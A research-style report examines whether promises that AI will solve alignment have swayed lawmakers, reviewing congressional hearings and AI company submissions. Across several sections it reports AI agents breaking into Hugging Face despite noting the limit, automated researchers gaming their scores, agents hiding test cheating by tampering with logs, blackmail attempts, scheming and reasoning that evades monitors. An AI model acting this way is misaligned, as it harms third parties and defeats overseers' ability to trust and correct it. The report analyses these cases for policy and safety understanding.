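# Have promises that AI will solve alignment shaped how lawmakers and regulators see AI risk?

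## What is the promise, and what would influence on lawmakers look like?

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend, including in situations its training did not cover. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers employ researchers to work on it, but none can show that it has a method that will work for systems much more capable than people. Several developers plan to give much of the remaining research to AI itself. In this approach, called automated alignment, AI systems do a growing share of the research on how to align later, more capable systems.

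Some people in the industry go further and tell the public or policymakers that automated alignment will solve, or largely solve, the alignment problem. Here, "the promise" means that claim. Legislators are now deciding whether to put legal duties on AI developers, and anyone who expects the central technical problem to be solved has less reason to hurry. It is harder to establish whether the promise has slowed anyone down, and the answer depends partly on exactly what developers have promised.

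### Alignment research that AI systems already do

Developers train an AI model and watch how it handles tasks, rather than writing its behavior line by line, and sometimes it does things nobody wanted. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a coding test attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. One agent had noted that this was out of bounds and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes that the agents respected one limit, against manipulating people to gain access, but ignored others that followed from the same values. He calls this kind of failure to generalize the fundamental challenge of alignment.

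The usual way to train a model is to have people rate its answers and reward it for the ones they like. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), chapter *IIIc. Superalignment*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, described a case where it stops working, in which a model writes a million lines of code in a programming language it invented and the rater can't tell whether the code has a security hole.

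Researchers study a small version of this problem by having a weak AI model train a stronger one, with the weak model standing in for humans. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes what happened when the company gave that research to AI. The measure of success was the "performance gap recovered":

(strong model's score after weak teaching − weak model's score) ÷ (strong model's best possible score − weak model's score)

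A result of 0 means the strong model was no better than its teacher, and 1 means it reached its full ability. Two human researchers spent seven days refining four existing methods and got to 0.23. Nine copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, each with a workspace, a forum for sharing findings and a server that scored its ideas. They reached 0.97, for about $18,000. The copies worked 800 hours in total, far more than two people can in a week, so the comparison is uneven. But much of the appeal is being able to buy that many hours at $22 each. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the same work, that a shortage of human researchers is what holds alignment back.

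The result did not generalize well. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on coding, and it produced no statistically significant gain when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training systems. Some of the copies also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, so it had the strong model pick that answer and ignore the teacher. Staff found and discarded these entries. Anthropic had chosen the problem because it has a single objective score, which most alignment problems lack. It concluded that "human oversight remains essential".

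By August 2026 the work had moved closer to ordinary safety training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 reduced ten faults, including deception and sycophancy, and their methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The faults were "well-characterized" in that people had already identified them and built tests for them. Anthropic presented the work as a way for safety research to keep pace as AI begins to build itself.

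### From research assistant to recursive self-improvement

The full plan goes well beyond experiments like these. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical version. Developers first build agents that can do the experimental work, and confirm that the agents are not covertly pursuing goals of their own. They then use each generation of agents to gather evidence that the next one is safe, and hand over more of the research each time. Once the agents outperform people at every relevant task, they take over primary responsibility for the research. The plan works only if the first generation is trustworthy and each later one is a small enough advance for the previous generation to assess its safety.

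The same agents can also make AI more capable. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems driving the development of more capable successors with little human involvement. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, traces the idea to a 1965 essay by I. J. Good. It is now a goal at OpenAI, which announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a researcher could also work on alignment.

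So the process that is supposed to produce alignment also produces the systems that need aligning, and much depends on whether alignment or capability research speeds up more. Lermen expects capability research to speed up more, because coding can be scored clearly on a benchmark and honesty can't. In his simplest model, research capability C grows at a rate proportional to its current level, dC/dt = kC, so growth is exponential unless something like chip supply or slow experiments limits it. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan…* (2026), Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, said there may be only about a year between the automation of AI research and systems beyond human control.

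### The strong form and the conditional form

The promise has a strong form, that AI will solve alignment, and a conditional form, that AI can help solve it if people check its work or slow down AI development.

Aschenbrenner came close to the strong form in *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that easy early gains would take researchers part of the way, and that they would then have "millions of automated AI researchers to get us the rest of the way". OpenAI had already started its Superalignment team on similar hopes. The team set itself a four-year deadline, according to the AXRP podcast's episode *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever and later moved to Anthropic, made a more careful argument in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He reasons that people need to build a model that matches them at alignment research and that they can trust to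 do it, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. If humans could work out the answer, such a model "can figure it out as well".

The difficult part is trusting the models' work. Leike thinks that people will be able to read and check the work of a human-level automated researcher, since it is in their own field. But he reports that his team made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks that have no clear standard of success, and he counts automated alignment research among them. He answers that researchers can make parts of the work measurable, and have models try many ideas and replicate the interesting results.

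Both authors qualify their confident statements. Leike warns that "Just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved", and Aschenbrenner ends his chapter by complaining that "We're counting way too much on luck here". Someone who sees only the confident statement, in a news story or a briefing, will think the author expressed more certainty than he did.

AI companies have not uniformly told governments to relax. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that automated research "could help us solve alignment", but conceded that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely and could not assume that safety work would keep up. Writing the same day, Pachocki wanted to direct automated research toward alignment and to coordinate a slowdown where confidence was lacking. He also asked for mandatory safety standards that auditors, governments or international bodies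 could enforce. In July, he had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking for ways to slow AI development, along with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and senior scientists from Meta and Google DeepMind (Fortune, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

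The promise depends on demanding conditions, including that people can check the work and that companies redirect effort to safety. Lermen estimates that 10,000 automated researchers would produce about a trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, while a thousand people reading full time would get through about 100 million words in the same time. 80,000 Hours notes that no company has committed to moving a specific amount of its AI labor to safety when the time comes.

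### Two claims that sound similar

Two other arguments that lawmakers hear for building stronger models are easy to mistake for the promise that AI will solve alignment. One is that researchers need advanced models to study. Pachocki writes that progress on alignment has been "very intertwined with general AI progress", and gives the example of monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, which became possible only once reasoning models existed. Under this argument, humans may still do all the research.

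The other is that society needs capable AI to defend itself against other AI. Pachocki calls this the strongest argument he knows for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, for uses such as securing infrastructure and stopping rogue agents. Defensive AI of this kind has to be aligned already, so the argument assumes the alignment that the promise is supposed to deliver.

Even careful readers can confuse the promise that AI will solve alignment with the claim that AI can help defend against hostile AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, summarizes Pachocki as arguing that recursive self-improvement may itself be the best defense against AI going rogue. Pachocki's sentence is about defensive systems, and he discusses recursive self-improvement separately, with much more worry. The difference matters for reading the political record, because a senator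 who says that America needs the best AI to stop hostile AI has not repeated the promise, even if the remark leads to the same vote.

### How the promise could weaken a law

The suspected mechanism runs as follows:

1. A lawmaker, or an aide who briefs one, hears that AI will solve alignment later.
2. The lawmaker believes it, at least enough to expect that the worst danger will have shrunk by the time very capable systems arrive.
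3. Rules for developers now look less necessary, or premature.
4. The lawmaker supports a weaker bill, a later start date or no bill.

It can break down at any point. Some people find the plan alarming when they first hear it; 80,000 Hours introduces it as sounding "circular, almost satirical". Others accept the technical optimism but still want regulation. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, thinks safe AI is possible but that companies will not produce it unless the law makes them. If a lawmaker takes the conditional form of the promise seriously, it is closer to an argument for rules than against them, because somebody has to make sure that the checking happens. The promise probably reassures lawmakers only if its conditions have been dropped by the time it reaches them.

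The promise also gives more reason to oppose some measures than others. A pause is a deliberate halt or slowdown in developing the most capable AI systems, whether voluntary or required by law. Someone who expects stronger models to do the alignment research has a direct reason to oppose a long pause, since it would delay those models. A binding rule is a legal duty on developers that a public authority can enforce. It may be as modest as a duty to report accidents, which the promise gives hardly any reason to oppose. In a footnote to *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner says that he is a strong optimist about solving the alignment problem and that he argued against policies like an AI pause. The two views are compatible, but he does not say that one led to the other, and he was not a legislator.

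### Four levels of influence

"Influence" covers anything from having sat through a briefing to having changed a vote, so it helps to split it into levels.

| Level | What it means | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | A policymaker heard the promise | A hearing transcript, a submission the policymaker demonstrably read, or a record of what a speaker said at a meeting |
| Uptake | The policymaker repeated it | A speech, report or official document that states the promise as the policymaker's own view |
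| Reliance | The policymaker gave it as a reason | A statement that connects the promise to a position on a particular measure |
| Effect | The policymaker decided differently because of it | A comparison with what would otherwise have happened, such as a draft that changed after a briefing for no other apparent reason |

Evidence for one level does not establish the next, and even exposure can be hard to confirm. In September 2026 The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reported plans for an hour-long private session where senators would hear from Cotra and two other speakers. Cotra has discussed the companies' plan at length in public, so she may well have raised it. But we can't tell from a guest list what anyone said, and senators who heard about the plan from her would probably have heard her reasons for doubting it too.

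Suppose a senator hears the strong form of the promise from a company scientist and repeats it in a speech the next month. This is uptake, but the senator may still vote for strict rules. If the senator instead cites the promise when opposing a licensing bill, that is reliance, which is much stronger evidence. However, politicians often have several reasons for a vote and choose which one to give. A senator who had opposed every licensing bill for ten years would have opposed this one too. To show an effect, a researcher needs grounds for thinking that the senator would have acted differently without the promise.

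The levels also differ in how visible they are. An aide could hear the promise over lunch and take a clause out of a draft because of it, and no public speech or report would mention the change.

### When relying on the promise would be reasonable

Showing that the promise influenced a policymaker at any of these levels would not show that the policymaker was wrong to rely on it. Legislators constantly base decisions on what experts expect, and if automated alignment is going to work, it is sensible to take that into account.

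The technical case for the promise is unsettled. Geoffrey Irving co-wrote the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, which warns that automated research could produce convincing but false assurances of safety. In a June 2026 interview that Tom Reed summarized for 80,000 Hours, Irving said that the companies' plans might work, but that compelling evidence was missing for the step from human-level systems to superhuman ones. It would be within the range of informed opinion for a lawmaker to give the promise some weight on that basis, but not to treat the matter as settled.

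A sound promise would also justify only some decisions. AI would have to solve alignment before the dangerous systems arrived, and companies would have to put enough of their AI labor into alignment while competitors were putting theirs into capability. Even then, the promise would be a poor reason to vote against requiring companies to publish safety tests, because those tests are one of the few ways outsiders can find out whether the promise is coming true.

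## Have lawmakers heard the promise in testimony?

Exposure is the easiest of the four levels to test, because congressional committees publish much of what witnesses tell them. In the transcripts or reports of four hearings between 2023 and 2026 where the promise might well have come up, no witness says that AI will solve alignment. In 2023, two witnesses briefly mentioned AI helping with safety work, and no senator pursued it. By 2026, witnesses were warning senators about companies' plans to automate AI research. The Senate also held a private forum on alignment in 2023, and the participants' written statements are public.

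| Event | Witnesses | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Judiciary subcommittee, July 25, 2023 | Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell | Transcript of the spoken hearing |
| Senate AI Insight Forum, December 6, 2023 | Bengio, Malo Bourgon, Hodan Omaar, Jared Kaplan, Aleksander Mądry and others | Individual written statements |
| Senate Judiciary subcommittee, September 17, 2024 | Helen Toner, William Saunders, Margaret Mitchell, David Evan Harris | Transcript and written testimony |
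| House hearing on AI and China, June 2025 | Jack Clark, Mark Beall, Thomas Mahnken | A blogger's account of the video |
| Senate Homeland Security subcommittee, September 30, 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo, Marius Hobbhahn, Chris Painter, Paul Ohm, Kurt Gaudette | Kokotajlo's spoken remarks and a news report |

A transcript or complete statement can show that a speaker didn't mention something, but a news report can't, because the reporter may have left it out. Since the accounts of the 2025 and 2026 hearings are news reports, they only weakly support claims about what nobody said there. All five events took place in the US Congress, so they don't show what members of the UK, Canadian or European parliaments have heard.

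### Two passing remarks in July 2023

OpenAI had announced its Superalignment team about three weeks before the July 2023 hearing, so automated alignment was in the news. The witnesses were well placed to discuss it. Amodei runs Anthropic, Bengio helped invent the methods behind modern AI, and Russell had spent a decade on the problem of controlling AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), covers two and a quarter hours, much of it about elections, chip factories in Taiwan and harm to consumers.

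Amodei made the remark while answering a question about wages. Senator Josh Hawley had read that contractors in Kenya earned between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour, on average, for screening violent and sexual text for ChatGPT, and he asked how common this was. Amodei replied that Anthropic used a method called constitutional AI, in which one copy of an AI system helps train another to follow written principles. He said the method substantially reduces this kind of human labor but does not eliminate it.

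Constitutional AI, which Anthropic was already using, is a case of AI doing alignment work, but Amodei presented it as a labor practice. He did not say that AI would do alignment research or that the method would work on systems smarter than people, and he had told Hawley earlier in the hearing that it was not perfect. Hawley said "that's good" and moved on to whether American workers would get the jobs.

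Bengio came closer to making the promise. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, wanted a new agency to develop countermeasures against AI that escapes human control, and he asked whether they were achievable. Bengio estimated that the right regulation could make a rogue AI perhaps 100 times less likely, but he said some danger would remain, especially from people who ignore the rules. He also wanted investment in countermeasures for that reason. "AI is going to help us with that," he said, though he added that developing them would take care to avoid creating the problem they were meant to solve.

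This resembles the conditional form of the promise, but Bengio was talking about defending society against a rogue AI, not AI solving alignment. Blumenthal thanked him and turned to Russell. Russell mentioned Bengio's idea of using AI against rogue AI, then recommended a different approach, computers that refuse to run any code unless they can prove it is safe.

Some of the witnesses were optimistic about solving the problem, but for other reasons. Russell expected researchers to develop provably safe AI, which governments could then require. Amodei said of measuring the dangers of AI models, "Once we measure that, I feel it's all going to work out well", though he also worried about whether there was enough time. Blumenthal told the witnesses that he didn't expect a pause in AI development, but he attributed this to a commercial "gold rush". The five senators who attended could have learned,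 if they listened carefully, that AI can help train AI. At most, this briefly exposed them to the conditional form of the promise, and none of them took it up.

### The forum on alignment

In December 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues held a forum called "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". The forum was private, so the participants' published statements show what they wanted senators to know but not how the senators responded.

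Bengio, Bourgon and Omaar all came from outside the AI companies. They disagreed about how seriously to take the danger, and none of them mentioned a plan for AI to do alignment research. In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), Bengio told senators that nobody knew how to create advanced AI that reliably follows its developers' intent. He again proposed building "aligned, defensive AIs", this time in government-funded nonprofit laboratories spread across several democracies. The laboratories would also work on alignment. He warned that racing to build defensive AIs without more progress on control would create the danger they were supposed to prevent. He mentioned that AI systems might engineer more advanced AI, but as something a system with bad goals might do to pursue them.

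Bengio also addressed, in part of his statement, arguments that he did not find reassuring enough. His example was the suggestion that a developer could simply unplug a dangerous system. If senators had been hearing that AI would solve alignment, this would have been a natural place to respond, although he did refer them to a longer list of arguments on his blog.

Bourgon heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has studied the alignment of smarter-than-human AI since long before the current AI companies existed. Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement*, called alignment a problem that "humanity is nowhere near solving" and thought the research might take generations. A believer in automated alignment would reply that AI could do generations of research in a few years, but Bourgon did not discuss this possibility. He described automated scientific discovery as a benefit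 people could enjoy after they had aligned AI, whereas the promise is that automated research will produce the alignment. A senator who read his statement would not have learned from it that companies hoped to hand the problem to AI.

Omaar (2023), an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, was much less alarmed. In *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios*, she compared talk of "God-like AI" to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider would produce a black hole and destroy the Earth. She still thought policymakers had to contend with the risk, and proposed an institute to detect human-level AI if anyone built it, modeled on the search for extraterrestrial life. Ng (2023), in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, went further and called fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped". Omaar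 and Ng could have made a senator less worried, but by casting doubt on the problem rather than by promising that AI would solve alignment.

Two AI companies also submitted statements. Kaplan (2023), in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, introduced Anthropic as a company founded to build "reliable, interpretable, and steerable AI systems", and predicted that AI would have effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, perhaps starting within a decade. For OpenAI, Mądry (2023), in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry*, focused on catastrophic risk and the Preparedness team, which he led. The leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team would have been more likely to describe automated alignment, because their team worked on it. The promise does not appear in the statements by Bengio, Bourgon and Omaar, but that doesn't show whether it appears in the two companies' statements, so it remains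 unclear whether OpenAI or Anthropic described automated alignment at the forum.

### The Superalignment team without its plan

William Saunders, a former member of the Superalignment team who had spent three years at OpenAI, testified the following September at a hearing for people who had worked inside AI companies. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) told senators, "No one knows how to ensure that AGI systems will be safe and controlled." (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) He said that the usual training method, rewarding good behavior, would not be enough for systems that could manipulate their supervisors or hide misbehavior until after release. He said the Superalignment team, whose job was to find new approaches, no longer existed, and that its leaders and many of its main researchers had resigned after struggling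 to get the resources they needed.

Saunders told senators that the team had collapsed, but not that it had hoped to succeed by building an AI system that could do alignment research. He may have had more pressing things to say in a short statement, such as asking for whistleblower protections.

Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024) records Blumenthal reading out parts of Leike's resignation post, including the concern that OpenAI was not on course to get safety problems right, and asking all the witnesses whether they agreed. Saunders, whom Leike had managed, talked about preventing theft of the models, users who trick models into ignoring their rules, and models that might be smarter than the people supervising them. Margaret Mitchell, who had worked on ethics at Google, said that companies usually leave staff like her out of important decisions. This was the best opening in the five events to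 discuss the promise, because a senator had brought up the head of the Superalignment team by name and one of its former members was there to answer. Yet nobody mentioned that AI was supposed to do the alignment work, either in the opening statements or in the rounds of questions.

*Written testimony of Helen Toner* (Toner, 2024) focuses on the gap between what people discuss inside AI companies and what policymakers discuss. Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, said the gap was biggest on AGI, which many policymakers saw as science fiction or marketing and some company insiders expected within one to three years. Her written testimony does not mention AI doing alignment research. She called the science of managing AI's risks immature, and said that some researchers had promising ideas that would take time and had far less funding than efforts to make AI smarter.

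Toner did report that companies argue it is too early to regulate because the science of making AI safe is still new. This argument differs from the promise that AI will solve alignment, although both are reasons to wait. A company can argue that nobody yet knows what the rules should require without expecting AI to do the missing science. Toner considered a "wait and see" approach totally inadequate because the companies were not waiting for the science before they built more capable systems.

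### What reassured lawmakers instead

Senators at the 2024 hearing recalled reassurances from AI executives. Blumenthal said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had sat in his office and assured him that there would be "safeguards, red teams, all kinds of guardrails". (A red team attacks a system to find its faults.) Hawley read aloud from Altman's 2023 testimony to the subcommittee, in which Altman listed extensive testing, reviews by outside experts, independent audits and monitoring. Hawley asked Toner whether this was accurate. She said that one could describe the company's activities that way, and that the question was how much was enough and who decided.

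Neither senator recalled hearing that AI would do the alignment work. Hawley complained about executives' "rosy predictions", but he meant predictions that AI would be wonderful for the country and its workers. The senators may not have remembered everything they were told, and Altman may have said more in Blumenthal's office than Blumenthal repeated. Still, if automated alignment had been a large part of how OpenAI reassured these two senators, they would probably have mentioned it at a hearing about whether to believe OpenAI.

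Testing was also the main reassurance on AI misbehavior at the 2025 House hearing. According to thezvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Representative Neal Dunn asked Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, about an experiment in which the company's model Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer, and about "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until something activates them. Clark said safety testing might catch such problems. Dunn replied, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better." When another member asked whether some outside testing should be mandatory, Clark gave a version of the argument Toner had reported. He thought it was "too early", and that government and industry first had to agree on what the tests should be, ideally within a year.

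A company can test a model it has already built, and an outsider can ask to see the results, whereas automated alignment would depend on research that AI has not yet done, on systems that do not yet exist. Even if Altman's or Clark's assurances made some lawmakers feel less urgency about AI risk, those assurances did not include a promise that AI would solve alignment.

### Automated research reaches Congress

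Representative Nathaniel Moran raised the subject of AI doing its own research at the 2025 House hearing. He said that programmers no longer write the rules an AI system follows, and that "AI systems will soon have the capability to conduct their own research and development." Clark answered that the matter urgently needed more research and that nobody would want an AI capable of blackmail to design its successor. Moran then asked which line the United States could not allow China to cross. Mark Beall, another witness, said it was automated research and development.

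Moran gave Clark an opportunity to say that automated researchers would also work on alignment, but Clark instead warned him that a misaligned system could pass on its faults. The account by thezvi is a summary, so it can't prove that nobody made the optimistic case. But he repeatedly criticizes Clark for reassuring members too much, so he would have had good reason to report a claim that AI would solve alignment. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said he was working on a bill to require that AGI be aligned with human values, which would make its developers responsible for alignment.

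The September 2026 hearing, "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", took place two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Hawley, who chaired the hearing, said Altman had declined an invitation to testify. None of the five witnesses Liu quotes worked for an AI developer. OpenAI had written that same month that automated research could help solve alignment, and Altman would have been the obvious person to explain this to senators and answer their questions.

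Daniel Kokotajlo used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now leads a research nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing toward AI that outperforms the best humans at everything, and planned to get there by automating AI research and development. He said AI already wrote almost all the code at companies like these, and they had started training it to do the rest of the research process. He gave them about a 50% chance of succeeding by the end of 2028.

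Kokotajlo then described what would be left for people to do. He said they are now like managers of AI employees, but after automation they would be more like the board of a company staffed entirely by AI. The company would have hundreds of times as many agents as the thousand or so that attacked Hugging Face, and everything would happen faster and faster. People would be "reliant on AI-generated explanations to understand what's happening". As evidence that this had begun, he quoted Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who had written that he barely looks at raw code anymore and struggles to engage deeply with his models' explanations. Selsam was describing only his own habits, but he works at a company that is trying to automate its research.

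This is a serious problem for the conditional form of the promise, which depends on people checking the work, because a board that knows only what management tells it would struggle to check anything.

Kokotajlo also argued that companies could believe they had aligned their systems when they hadn't. He compared alignment to psychology rather than engineering, and thought that fast-moving companies were especially likely to mistake "duct tape that will fall off later" for a solution. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had apparently gone through some alignment training and had reasonable-looking scores on alignment tests. He expected such mistakes to become harder to notice, for three reasons:

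- Models increasingly recognize when people are testing them, so good behavior in a test will soon be almost no evidence of how they will behave in new situations.
- Researchers have been able to follow a model's thinking by reading its written reasoning, and this is becoming less reliable.
- Models are becoming superhuman at hacking, and some have already tried to fool grading systems and doctor the records of what they did.

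He quoted Selsam again: "Models will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not." If this is right, automated alignment could fail while appearing to succeed, as Bowkis and colleagues also warned.

Testimony at the same hearing from Chris Painter, the president of METR, supports part of this. He said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. The agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and spent days trying to hide it, including by interfering with logs. So models already conceal what they are doing, but investigators were able to reconstruct all of this in detail. Kokotajlo's fear that people might not notice until it was too late is a forecast about far more capable systems in a year or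 two.

In his spoken statement, Kokotajlo talked about automating AI research in general but did not tell the senators that companies expect some of the automated researchers to work on alignment, which is the companies' main answer to the danger he was describing. The senators therefore heard a strong objection to automated alignment but not the case for it. He also asked the government to intervene. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic use around half of their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested cutting this to perhaps 10% and using the rest for things like safety research and serving customers. In Liu's report, nobody at the hearing objects that this would delay the automated researchers who were supposed to solve alignment, as someone who trusted the promise might.

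Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. Liu reports that he gave a similar timeline, saying the leading developers could have fully automated AI researchers within two years. He told senators that models already engage in "scheming", knowingly deceiving people while pursuing other goals, and that AI's capabilities were improving faster than researchers' tools for monitoring and controlling it.

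Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hobbhahn how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn said. The year before, researchers had found that one of OpenAI's models did some of its reasoning in text that wasn't entirely English and that they couldn't fully understand. When asked how anyone could monitor such a system, Hobbhahn said there was no reliable technical solution yet. Developers could train more models to understand the language, but he said this "seems like a very brittle solution".

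This exchange is the closest these hearings come to a public discussion of the promise. Hobbhahn considered using AI to keep other AI under control, and advised a lawmaker not to count on it. The method he called brittle, having one model translate another's reasoning, is narrower than automated alignment because the translating model is not doing research. But the weakness he pointed to probably applies to both. People can't tell whether a translation is right if they can't read the original reasoning, or whether alignment research works if they can't follow it.

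Kokotajlo wanted to slow the automation of research directly, while Hobbhahn recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development, stronger monitoring, and keeping models' reasoning in a form that people can inspect. A company would need all three of Hobbhahn's measures to rely on automated alignment responsibly, so his advice is compatible with the conditional form of the promise, but Kokotajlo's "recipe for disaster" warning is not.

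The prospect of automated research led the senators Liu quotes to argue about whether stricter safeguards would let China get ahead, and Hawley wanted developers to pay for damage their systems cause. The senators did not discuss whether AI could align AI.

### Advocates and critics

On this record, lawmakers heard about automated research more often from people who distrust it than from people counting on it. Two Anthropic executives came close to the subject when Amodei mentioned a training method in 2023 and Clark warned in 2025 about AI designing its successors. Bengio thought AI could help with defense, but he included a warning both times he raised the idea. Kokotajlo and Hobbhahn gave the fullest accounts, and both were trying to alarm the senators. The private Senate briefing planned for September 2026 probably also featured more distrust than optimism, since The Next Web listed Geoffrey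 Hinton and Max Tegmark, two of the best-known scientists warning about AI, as speakers alongside Ajeya Cotra.

The balance of testimony partly reflects how Congress chooses witnesses. The 2024 hearing was for insiders who had left AI companies or had concerns about them, and a hearing called "Rogue AI" will attract witnesses who worry about that risk. Altman, the only person known to have been invited who might have made the case for automated alignment, refused the invitation. Testimony is therefore weak evidence of the mix of views lawmakers hear overall.

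Company executives may also have their own reasons to avoid the promise in public testimony. An executive who tells a senator that AI will work out how to align superintelligence has to admit that the company doesn't know how to do it. The senator would then ask what happens if the AI can't do it either. Talking about red teams and audits is safer, because the company can point to work it has already done.

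An executive speaking privately has less reason to be careful. Altman gave Blumenthal his assurances in the senator's office, with no transcript, and the public knows about them only because Blumenthal described them at a later hearing.

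## Have AI companies put the promise in submissions to governments?

Written submissions are a good record of what companies want governments to think, because companies choose the words in advance. OpenAI included a version of the promise in a document for the UK's AI Safety Summit in October 2023, but did not ask the government for anything. When it asked the White House for lighter rules in 2025, it based its argument on competition with China and did not mention automated alignment. In September 2026, it described automated alignment to policymakers again, this time with conditions, and asked Congress for mandatory rules.

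### A four-year goal for the UK summit

In July 2023, OpenAI and other AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. That October, about a week before the summit at Bletchley Park, OpenAI published a report on its progress, *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (OpenAI, 2023), which it presents on its website as one of its contributions to the summit. The report is mostly about testing, computer security and ways to mark AI-generated images. It discusses automated alignment in a few sentences under one of its nine headings.

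OpenAI began those sentences by admitting that its alignment methods relied on people supervising AI, and that "these techniques will not work for superintelligence". It had set a goal of solving this problem within four years. Its Superalignment team would build "a near human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use a large amount of computing power to scale up the work. OpenAI planned to give the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by June 2023.

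OpenAI did not ask the UK government for money, new rules or freedom from rules. An official could have read the passage as a reason to regulate, because a leading developer was conceding that it had no working method for controlling the systems it was preparing for. But OpenAI also named a deadline, a method and a budget, which might have suggested that the problem was being dealt with.

The summit passage doesn't fit either form of the promise neatly. It falls short of the strong form because OpenAI stated a goal without predicting that it would succeed. But it also leaves out the qualifications and warnings OpenAI gave in July, when it announced the team. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) includes the warning that "we're not guaranteed to succeed". In a footnote, OpenAI wrote that solving the problem included convincing other researchers, with evidence, that it was solved. OpenAI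 hoped its findings would at least help others plan if it didn't reach a very high level of confidence in its solutions. It also warned that superintelligence could lead to human extinction, and wrote that managing the risks would require new institutions for governance.

The July announcement also explains how the team would decide whether to trust its automated researcher. AI systems would help people judge work too difficult for them to judge alone. Automated tools would search the model for bad behavior and problems in its internal workings. The team would also train misaligned models on purpose, to check that its methods caught them. An official who read only the summit report would not have known about these tests, or perhaps even that the AI was supposed to find the answer. Leike said more bluntly on the AXRP podcast that July that the plan was to train the researcher and "then ask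 that automated alignment researcher to figure out how to align superintelligence".

OpenAI may have dropped the caveats to save space, since it was describing its whole safety program in one report. If it had mainly wanted to reassure the UK government, it would probably have cut the admission that current methods would fail.

### What became of the 20%

The pledge was smaller than it sounds because it covered a fixed amount of compute, which would shrink as a share of the total as OpenAI acquired more chips. If the total grew tenfold, the share would fall from 20% to 2%.

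OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, less than seven months after the summit report. Sutskever and Leike both left that week, and Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that the company would fold the team into its wider research. Kahn (2024) interviewed about half a dozen people familiar with the team for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous…*, and all of them said it had never received anything close to 20%. The team got compute in each quarterly budget and could ask for more in between, but managers routinely turned down these requests. One source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

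Kahn's sources were anonymous, some because they feared losing their jobs or their shares, and OpenAI did not respond to him. But Leike had said publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute", and the sources agreed about the shortfall, though they disagreed about when it began.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its pledge, because it promised the compute over four years, ending in mid-2027, without saying how much would come in each. One source told Kahn that this could have meant 1% or 2% for the first three years and most of it in the fourth.

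In a July 2024 letter to Sam Altman, Brian Schatz and four other senators first asked whether OpenAI planned to honor the commitment (US Senate, 2024). Their footnotes link to the original announcement, to Kahn's article and, for a later question, to the UK summit report. The announcement and the summit report are both OpenAI documents that describe the automated alignment researcher. Somebody working on the letter had found them, though the senators may not have read them. This is stronger evidence of exposure to the promise than anything in the congressional hearings.

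The senators asked whether OpenAI would dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety", but they did not ask whether the plan could work. OpenAI's pledge was somewhat narrower, since it covered only the compute the company had secured by mid-2023 and was for aligning superintelligence.

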